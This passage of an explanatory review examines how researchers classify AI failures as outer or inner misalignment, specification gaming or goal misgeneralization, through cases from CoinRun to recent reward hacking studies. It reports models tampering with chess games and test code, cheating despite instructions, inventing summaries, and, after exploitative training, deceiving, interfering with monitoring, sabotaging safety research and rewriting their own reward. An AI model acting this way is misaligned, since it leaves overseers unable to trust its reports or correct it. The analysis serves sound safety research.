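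Hubinger replied that one can require the policy to be optimal for the situations it will actually encounter. Wentworth accepted this as a valid definition but still thought the names were misleading. He concluded that the two of them had mostly been using the same words for different things, though Hubinger disputed part of his account of the difference.

Wentworth and Hubinger disagree, in more formal terms, about whether the training environment is part of the specification, with Wentworth including it and Hubinger excluding it. Wentworth's argument is valid under his definition, but that definition puts the standard examples of misgeneralization in the same category as the boat race, so it cannot be used to keep two separate lists.

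### Rewards that nobody gave

A reader of Shah's quiz results objected to sorting by objectives for a different reason. Researchers can often find out what reward a system would have received in a new situation by running the reward function or asking the human judges. But he argued that a reward the system never received cannot have influenced it, so it makes no sense to classify the failure by that reward. Shah agreed that this was another good reason to be sceptical of the rule.

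The same objection applies to the counterfactual test that DeepMind's researchers proposed for InstructGPT. If nobody ranked a polite refusal, the labelers' opinion of polite refusals had no effect on the model.

A hypothetical reward can still be useful evidence, even though the objection is right about causes. The code that scored the coins in training would also have scored a moved coin, so running it on new levels helps show what the designers had asked for. The inference is weaker with human judges, because programmers in a human farm are not applying the standards they applied at work. A hypothetical reward also helps anyone planning more training to predict whether new situations would correct the behaviour or reinforce it.

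Byrnes defends the distinction between outer and inner failures only for systems whose reward depends on what they do and not on what they are thinking. He calls a failure outer when the system is rewarded for doing the wrong thing, and inner when it is rewarded for doing the right thing for the wrong reasons. He called both versions of the human farms case inner because training never rewarded the system for behaviour that the programmers did not want.

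His practical argument is that a reward of this kind cannot be improved once it rarely or never favours the wrong behaviour. The system may still acquire bad motives, and a different training environment might help, but replacing the reward with another one based on behaviour would only make things worse. He has in mind systems such as AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other board games, whose code awards 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Such systems choose plans using a separate, learned estimate of how good the plans are, which can be wrong even if the reward is perfect.

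Shah recognized this as his own feedback-based rule, with "good feedback" defined by outputs alone. He didn't object to its logic, but he thought most real failures would be complicated mixtures and asked how many pieces of bad feedback it would take to make a failure count as outer. Byrnes's definition gives no number. Researchers could use it to classify the boat race immediately, but not a language model whose thousands of human ratings include some mistakes.

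### Five cases under four rules

The table applies Shah's three rules and Wentworth's definition to five cases. The answers come only from applying the rules, except where a researcher has classified a case in print. "Good feedback" here means feedback that rewards good outputs, whatever the system's reasons for them.

| Case | By objectives | By the feedback received | By root cause | By Wentworth's definition |
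|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat race | Outer | Outer | Outer | Outer |
| CoinRun | Inner | Inner | Inner | Outer |
| InstructGPT's advice on stealing | Depends on what the labelers would have preferred | Depends on how they ranked answers to harmful questions | Outer, if OpenAI's explanation is right | Outer, unless refusing would have scored better in training |
| Mushroom networks | Outer if the order of the items is part of the objective | Inner, or a capability failure | Inner, or a capability failure | Outer |
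| Pull-request system | Depends on whether the objective was useful code or merges | Inner | Disputed | Outer |

Only the boat race has the same classification in every column. CoinRun has the same classification under all three of Shah's rules, and he gives the boat race and CoinRun as his examples of failures that can be classified cleanly. In both, a computer calculates the reward, so there is no doubt about what the designers would have rewarded. But a computed reward isn't enough to settle the classification. The mushroom experiment also had one, and its classification depends on whether the alternating order of food and poison counts as part of what the researchers specified.

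People who sort failures by root cause can still disagree about which causes are inner and which are outer. The pull-request system seems to be an example. Every reward in the story was correct, which suggests an inner failure under Ngo's version of the rule. But the reader who thought the plain version of the story was probably outer said that he was also thinking of root causes. Shah interpreted him as counting a poor choice of training situations as an outer cause, as Wentworth does.

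The classification of InstructGPT is unsettled because facts are missing about what the labelers thought and ranked. OpenAI could in principle still supply some of them. More facts would not help classify the pull-request system by objectives, because Shah's scenario already includes everything that happened.

### Planning instead of sorting

Shah concluded that researchers should not try to classify arbitrary failures as outer or inner. He thought the two ideas were more useful for structuring a plan to build a safe system. One such plan is to decide what good feedback means, create a process that provides it, and then look for new situations where the system would behave badly and correct those failures. The second step resembles outer alignment and the third resembles inner alignment. Even when describing such a plan, he would avoid the two terms and discuss the quality of the feedback,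 the range of the training data and what the system knows that its overseers do not.

His doubts carry particular weight because he helped write the definition of goal misgeneralization. But he was objecting to using the categories for every failure, and he did not propose moving any example on either list. DeepMind's later workbook is compatible with his advice. It uses the narrower terms, and students classify four particular failures and may answer that it depends.

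Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, thinks the distinction is poor even as a plan. *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), summarizes his essay of the same name. He criticizes the strategy of capturing what people want very accurately in a loss function, training an AI system with it, and making the system care only about optimizing that function. He argues that each step contains either a serious and unnecessary difficulty or an unnecessary assumption. Byrnes agrees with Turner's title and does not think researchers should look for two unrelated solutions, but he still finds the distinction useful for cataloguing failures.

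Other researchers would keep parts of the scheme. One of Shah's readers wanted a clear category, within goal misgeneralization, for trained systems that internally search for ways to achieve a goal. Shah had no objection to using "inner" for that. Another reader thought researchers might have to drop the distinction, but that dividing up the problem had been productive. Ngo encourages researchers to switch between several definitions. He finds the test by reward most useful for talking to mainstream machine learning researchers, but prefers a definition based on a system's internal goals when he thinks about future systems.

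Leong (2024), in *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment*, traces part of the difficulty to the scope of the task. Suppose a system rewarded for correct answers kidnaps people and forces them to ask it easy questions. If its designers were trying to write down all human values, they clearly forgot to forbid kidnapping, and the failure is outer. If they only wanted a good question-answering system, it seems unreasonable to expect the reward to cover kidnapping, and the failure looks inner. Leong proposes that designers state which responsibilities belong to the reward and which to the rest of training.

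A reader replied that people use the two terms both for dangers and for parts of a solution, and Leong agreed that this distinction was probably a better way to clear up the confusion. When used for dangers, the terms distinguish disasters caused by bad rewards from those that would happen whatever the rewards were. Someone can accept that division without trying to solve each half separately. Researchers working on AI control, for example, try to prevent a system with bad goals from doing harm, whether or not anyone knows how to give it better ones.

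## Language models whose training rewards are not public

Nobody can judge whether training feedback was correct without knowing what it was. Langosco and colleagues knew CoinRun's reward exactly, and OpenAI published enough about InstructGPT for people to argue over its feedback. Developers of recent language models rarely disclose the rewards they used, so outsiders can observe a model cheating but have to guess what in its training caused it. Anyone applying DeepMind's two-question table to these cases would usually have to answer "It depends". Researchers have labelled them anyway, mostly as "specification gaming" or "reward hacking", which many recent writers treat as synonyms.

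### A chess game without a reward

In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues (2025) had language models play chess. Some of the reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, tampered with the game instead of winning by ordinary play.

*Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* independently tested five models on adapted versions of the chess game and three other scenarios. OpenAI's o3 cheated by far the most, often despite instructions not to, followed by OpenAI's o1-preview. Small changes to the prompt affected the results considerably. Another language model classified which runs were cheating, so the ranking also depends on its classifications.

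Bondarenko and colleagues call the behaviour specification gaming, but it is not obvious which specification the models gamed. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, an online essay, points out that their paper introduces the idea with systems that exploited a flawed training reward, which the essay calls "misspecified-reward exploitation". The paper then demonstrates it with models that cheat on a task described in the prompt, which the essay calls "task gaming". The study does not train a model or analyse how anyone else trained one. The essay does not call this usage wrong, since it is common, but warns that readers could easily take the result as a finding about the models' training rewards.

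At least one later review seems to have treated the two as the same. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies on how well they measured dangerous properties of AI systems. They define reward hacking as a reinforcement learning agent exploiting a misspecified reward, and classify the chess study as an example. They criticize its prompting, its imprecise definition and the small variety of its prompts, but still rate its measurement of the property as reasonable. By their definition, the study would need some evidence that a training reward was misspecified, but it has none, and they do not raise this objection.

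### Cheating on programming tests

Coding agents, which write and run programs with little supervision, provide many more examples. METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit, gave several models programming and AI research tasks. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models altering the tests or scoring code, or finding the answer the scorer compares theirs with. An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks and more than 43 times as often on another, or roughly 30% of runs. On one task, it eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that o3 cheated more on the second set because it could read the whole scoring function, though those tasks may also have been harder.

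METR adds in a footnote that o3 received no reward for its scores on these tasks. It takes the cheating as evidence that o3 learned to cheat for reward in training and then generalized to tests that resembled its training. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* accepts this as one plausible cause among several. Another is that correct rewards taught the model to be persistent, and that this persistence led it to cheat when a task was too hard. The recorded behaviour is the same under both explanations, but the failure began as specification gaming if training rewarded cheating, as METR infers, and is much closer to goal misgeneralization if the training rewards were correct.

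METR also asked o3 whether one of its plans to cheat followed the user's intention. o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten, although on some other tasks it reliably defended what it had done. METR then added various instructions to one task and ran each version 20 times. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces the results.

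| Instruction added to the task | Runs in which o3 planned to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

With 20 runs each, the gap between 80% and 95% is only three runs, so the request to use intended methods may not have made things worse, but none of the instructions helped much.

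Some of METR's decisions about what to count as reward hacking were difficult. In one task, o3 often wrongly assumed that the answers were stored somewhere and wrote code to read them. METR counted this as reward hacking because training might have instilled the habit, but acknowledged that looking for answers that do not exist may not be cheating. It left out another task in which models used forbidden operations, because the models might have forgotten the instruction, which would be a failure of competence.

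METR also counted failed attempts, which do not meet the gaming list's definition because it requires the system to literally satisfy the stated objective. METR uses the term for a tendency in the model, whereas the older list uses it for a result. Nobody seems to have objected to this, and the tendency is arguably more useful for a safety evaluator to count.

How evaluators treat cheating can greatly affect other measurements. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR was estimating the length of software tasks the model could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks would take a person. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more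 than 270 hours if it counted as success. The higher figure is beyond the range in which METR trusts its test.

### Three meanings of "specification"

In the chess study and METR's tests, "specification" could mean the instructions in the prompt, the score on the test, or the reward in training. These are easy to confuse because behavior that satisfies one often satisfies the others, but when a model cheats in violation of its instructions, whether it met the specification depends on which meaning is used.

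| Meaning of "specification" | Tampering with the chess game | Cheating on a task after the words "do not cheat" |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | Gaming if the wording, read literally, allows tampering | Not gaming, because the model disobeyed |
| Score on the test | Gaming if the altered game counts as a win | Gaming if the cheat raises the score |
| Reward in training | Unknown | Unknown |

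Oddly, the first meaning can classify the same behavior in two ways. If METR's original prompt left room for cheating, o3 was gaming its specification in the first row of METR's results, but only breaking a rule when it did the same thing in the third row.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts an action as gaming if the model's developers or users did not intend it and an evaluation function scores it highly. In one of the paper's eight settings, a model has to summarize several articles, but the file for one of them is empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring program, which checked only the format of the answers, and invented a summary of the missing article. The paper calls such cases "deployment-time specification gaming" to distinguish them from exploits that a model learns during training.

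Researchers have disagreed online about whether to call a model's behavior specification gaming when its training rewards are not public. One objected that when o3 deletes a test in ordinary use, no objective scores the result highly, since the user did not want cheating and "debug the code" does not mean deleting a test. Another replied with a hypothetical case in which someone builds a set of tasks with a scoring program and lends it to a friend, and a model gets a high score by doing something unwanted. This researcher argued that it would be strange if nobody could call this specification gaming until the friend revealed whether the score had been used for training.

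The reply is persuasive if the term is only meant to describe behaviour. But the lists also use their categories to explain where a failure came from, and a score the model never trained on cannot have caused the failure, as one of Shah's readers argued about hypothetical rewards. Krakovna's original announcement supports the critic on this point, because her typical cases were reinforcement learning agents and evolutionary algorithms, which the flawed score had shaped.

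### Testing what training might have done

Researchers who don't have the developers' records can still compare models before and after a stage of training. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues did this for four pairs of models whose weights are public. In each pair, the second model had been given more reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning, and it gamed the tests 32% to 170% more often than the first. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Much of the training had involved coding problems, so this fits the idea that the models learned to exploit tests during that training.

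But the comparison can't confirm it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues acknowledge that they lack the leading models' training environments and cannot tell how much of the gaming comes from exploits that earned reward and how much from styles of reasoning that the training encouraged. Some earlier models also made so little progress on complicated tasks that they had no chance to cheat, so part of the increase in gaming reflects greater ability.

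A smaller experiment shows that wrong rewards are not even necessary. Azarbal and colleagues, in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (2025), gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems in which one of the test cases was wrong. To pass every test, a program had to treat that case specially. They proceeded as follows:

1. They told the model to pass the tests even if this required special-casing. It did so 28% of the time.
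2. They kept only honest solutions, checking them with another language model and partly by hand.
3. They removed the instruction that had encouraged special-casing and trained the model on the honest solutions.
4. They tested the model on new problems of exactly the same kind.

The trained model special-cased more often than the original. When the instruction stayed in place during training, the rate fell. The increase probably occurred because training reinforced thinking about the tests, even though every final answer was honest. Half of the reasoning passages accompanying those answers mentioned the test cases, and 32% stated an intention to pass them. However, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already special-cased a lot, did so less after training on the same data, though still more than after ordinary training.

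Azarbal and colleagues explain in footnotes why neither older label fits their own example, and so question the categories themselves. If reward hacking means exploiting a misspecified training reward, it requires bad labels, and theirs were perfect. Goal misgeneralization requires training data that is underspecified relative to the test, and their training and test data came from the same distribution. The reward hacking label could still apply under the stricter of the two meanings of good feedback that Shah considered, in which an honest answer reached through suspicious reasoning does not deserve reward. Azarbal and colleagues consider the mechanism in their example almost certainly not the cause of cheating in leading models, so the example is useful as a counterexample to the idea that cheating implies a flawed reward.

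Rogero describes another way to investigate, which is to examine whom or what a model is trying to please. Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research trained versions of o3 to hold particular beliefs about what its users and developers wanted and what the grading program would reward. When these conflicted, o3 tended to favor what the grader would reward, and this tendency strengthened as its training progressed. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* says that its distinction would nearly disappear for a "reward seeker", a model that treats getting a high training reward as its task, but that no such model had been observed to the author's knowledge. The o3 result is some evidence of movement in that direction, though it does not show which of the original rewards were wrong.

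### Flaws that developers found in their own training

Some developers have begun to publish what went wrong in their training environments. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a developer's technical report, records 305 fixes across 114 collections of environment code during one training run. Some public environments leaked the answers, and others were broken, including one in which 982 tasks lacked programs they needed. The developers had checked the environments before training, but found many problems only when they trained increasingly capable models to maximize reward in them.

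*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), another developer's report, describes a recurring failure in which coding agents find and copy a published fix for the bug they are meant to repair. The developers cleaned up the environments and restricted access, then had a dedicated agent search for remaining weaknesses, repeating this until the agent could find no working exploit. Evaluations have the same problem. According to Rogero, the coding company Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on a standard programming benchmark, and the model judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution.

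Even if the training rewards were public, it would still be unclear how to classify the copying. When an agent special-cases a test, its program doesn't work, so rewarding it is clearly wrong. An agent that copies a published repair produces a working program, and a programmer who saw only the result would have no reason to mark it down. If good feedback means rewarding good outputs, the feedback was correct, and an agent that later searched for answers instead of solving new problems would have generalized badly. But if the designers meant to reward working out the repair, the feedback was wrong. Neither developer's report discusses the two lists, and this difficulty appears only when the lists' criteria are applied.

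### Flattery and goblins

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of the cause. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

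A simple sum shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal prefers a candid answer to a flattering one by 2 points, while users' ratings prefer the flattering one by 1 point. If *w* is the weight of the users' ratings, then

candid answer's advantage = 2 − *w*

With these invented numbers, the candid answer wins by a point when the weight is 1 and loses by a point when the weight is 3, although neither signal has changed. The mistake is in how the signals are combined, so someone who inspected the ratings one at a time might find nothing wrong.

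The flattery by OpenAI's new model looks like specification gaming, because the total reward apparently favoured it. Users in a small trial before the release also seemed to like the model, so misgeneralization is not needed to explain the failure. OpenAI uses neither label. It attributes the failure to several causes and presents this explanation as an early assessment. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite the episode as deployment-time specification gaming, whereas *Confusion around the term reward hacking* uses flattery as an example of exploiting a misspecified reward *without* gaming a task. Both agree that something rewarded the behaviour, but they disagree about whether a flattering reply games a task.

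A later case had two stages. Beginning with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces the habit partly to training for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select, in which the company had unknowingly given such metaphors especially high rewards. Rogero adds that OpenAI then trained new models on some of the resulting text, which spread the habit. In the first stage, the reward was flawed. In the second, new models learned the habit from examples that already contained it, so it could persist without the original reward. The whole episode can fairly be called specification gaming, though that label doesn't explain why the habit lasted.

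### One failure after another

In the goblin case, the habit that spread was the one OpenAI had rewarded. Anthropic researchers MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues found in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) that rewarding one kind of misbehaviour can also produce others. They trained models on coding tasks with exploitable scoring, and the models learned to exploit it. According to Rogero, the models then showed much higher rates of deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research. Further training on human feedback removed the misbehaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. Kunvar Thaman notes in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) that the wider misbehaviour appeared in only some of the evaluations.

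| Stage | Feedback | What the model did | Closest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on exploitable coding tasks | Rewarded exploits | Exploited the tasks | Specification gaming |
| Evaluation in other situations | None | Deceived and sabotaged | Generalization from a flawed score |
| After training on human feedback | Discouraged misbehaviour in conversation | Behaved well in conversation but not in complex tasks | Goal misgeneralization, if the feedback was correct |

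The middle row does not properly belong on either list. The coding tasks rewarded cheating, but as far as these accounts show, nothing rewarded sabotage, so specification gaming explains only the first row. DeepMind's plain-language description of goal misgeneralization also excludes the case because the feedback was wrong, although Shah and colleagues' formal definition might include it.

There is also good evidence that the second stage is a separate failure from the first. Anthropic found that it could reduce the wider misbehaviour with "inoculation prompting", which means telling the model during training that exploiting the tasks is acceptable. The model still earns reward for exploiting the tasks, but it generalizes differently, perhaps because it now learns that it was following instructions. Rogero cautions that researchers do not understand well why the method works, and that later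 work has found gaps in it.

Presenting reward hacking as compatible with being well aligned may have to be part of the task itself to prevent broader misalignment. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested putting this framing in about 56,000 documents and training models on them before the task. The models then trained on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, while control models used a version in which the researchers had closed the loopholes. The documents did not protect the models from becoming more broadly misaligned. The experimenters built both versions, so they knew exactly which rewards were flawed, which outsiders cannot know about a commercial model.

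The root-cause rule is hard to apply here. Fixing the coding tasks would have prevented the whole sequence, which suggests that the flawed reward is the root cause, but changing the instruction can prevent much of the later damage without changing the reward. A developer who heard only "specification gaming" might repair the tasks and overlook the instruction, while one who heard only "misgeneralization" might not repair the tasks.

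An earlier experiment had a similar sequence. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) trained models on a series of tasks that were progressively easier to exploit. As Uuk and colleagues describe it, some of the models then rewrote their own reward function in a new task, without being trained to. This happened in under 1% of attempts, but it persisted after the researchers retrained the models not to game the earlier tasks. Uuk and colleagues classify the entire study as reward hacking, although the reward rewriting is as much a result about generalization.

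Rogero reports that OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for over two months in 2026 while their training continued, and later attacked the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on tests. Rogero concludes that training had reinforced their exploit-seeking. That is plausible, but no matching model was trained without the exploits, so there is no way to tell from this case how much they contributed to the later attack.

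### Whether the lists have caught up

The saved copy of the gaming list has no example like these. But a participant in the online argument over terminology noted that the spreadsheet now includes a METR finding that o1-preview sometimes pretended to fine-tune a model to pass an evaluation. The participant admitted that one entry does not settle what the term means. The entry does suggest that Krakovna now accepts a high test score as the "stated objective", even where nobody has shown that the model was rewarded for similar behaviour in training.

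Nobody seems to have reported a comparable addition to the misgeneralization list. Adding one would be difficult because the definition requires correct feedback, which usually only the developer could confirm. Uuk and colleagues found only one study to assess under goal misgeneralization, by Betley and colleagues, and doubted whether it belonged there. They write that the behaviour might have been random or inconsistent, and that the definition itself seems to mix several kinds of failure. If curators add any behaviour that scores well on a test to the gaming list, but require proof of correct training before calling a case misgeneralization, recent cases will accumulate on the gaming list regardless of their causes.

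### Taxonomies that ask other questions

Several schemes from 2026 avoid this difficulty by sorting failures according to something easier to observe. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, ask which part of the evaluation the model exploits. Their four levels are:

- *Features:* the model exaggerates surface qualities that tend to score well, such as length or politeness.
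- *Representations:* it reaches a rewarded answer by a shortcut, for example by inventing the reasoning.
- *Evaluator:* it exploits blind spots in the person or model that judges it.
- *Environment:* it interferes with the tests, tools or observations through which anyone could check its work.

The levels usefully divide the older gaming list. Flattery belongs to the first level and test tampering to the last, although both are specification gaming if training rewarded them. Wang and colleagues also put camera-angle tricks in the last level, which would group the robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object with the coding agents that rewrite tests.

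They are less careful about misgeneralization, which they list among terms that are synonymous with reward hacking or closely related to it. Their own mathematics separates the two. They define the gap between what people want and what the score measures as

Δ = true reward − proxy reward

and say that reward hacking occurs when training favours outputs with a high proxy reward and a low true reward. When the CoinRun agent runs past the coin, it gets nothing on either measure. The gap is zero, so its behaviour is not reward hacking by their definition. No critic seems to have pointed this out.

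Other classification schemes are narrower. *RH-Detect* (2026) combines 11 public datasets into a 92,761-row benchmark and sorts the rows into six categories by what the model visibly did. In its reward tampering category, the model directly changes the mechanism that computes its score. *HARVE* (2026) sorts tricks that mislead reward models, such as citing invented legal cases or answering a slightly different question. *Avalon-M1* groups the flaws in its training environments by mechanism.

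| Scheme | Question it asks | Who can usually answer |
|---|---|---|
| The two DeepMind lists | Was the training feedback correct? | The developer |
| Wang and colleagues | What part of the evaluation does the model exploit? | Anyone who can inspect the evaluation |
| *RH-Detect* | What did the model visibly do? | Anyone with a record of its actions |
| *HARVE* | What kind of answer misleads the reward model? | Anyone who can query the reward model |
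| *Avalon-M1* | What flaw in the environment allowed the exploit? | The developer, or anyone with the environment |
| *Confusion around the term reward hacking* | Did the model exploit a training reward or a task in the prompt? | Outsiders for the task, the developer for the reward |

The newer questions are easier to answer partly because most of them are not about causes. *RH-Detect* puts a model that rewrites a test in the same category whether it learned to do so from a bad reward, from persistence or from reasoning about tests. These categories are enough for building a detector, but deciding how to retrain the model requires knowing the cause.

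Broad use of "reward hacking" has also undone some earlier classifications. Rogero applies the term to the X-ray classifier, which DeepMind's researchers had discussed as possible misgeneralization. He adds that the classifiers in that study did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Misgeneralization requires this kind of failure in a new situation, so the result strengthens the case for calling the example misgeneralization, even though Rogero calls it reward hacking.
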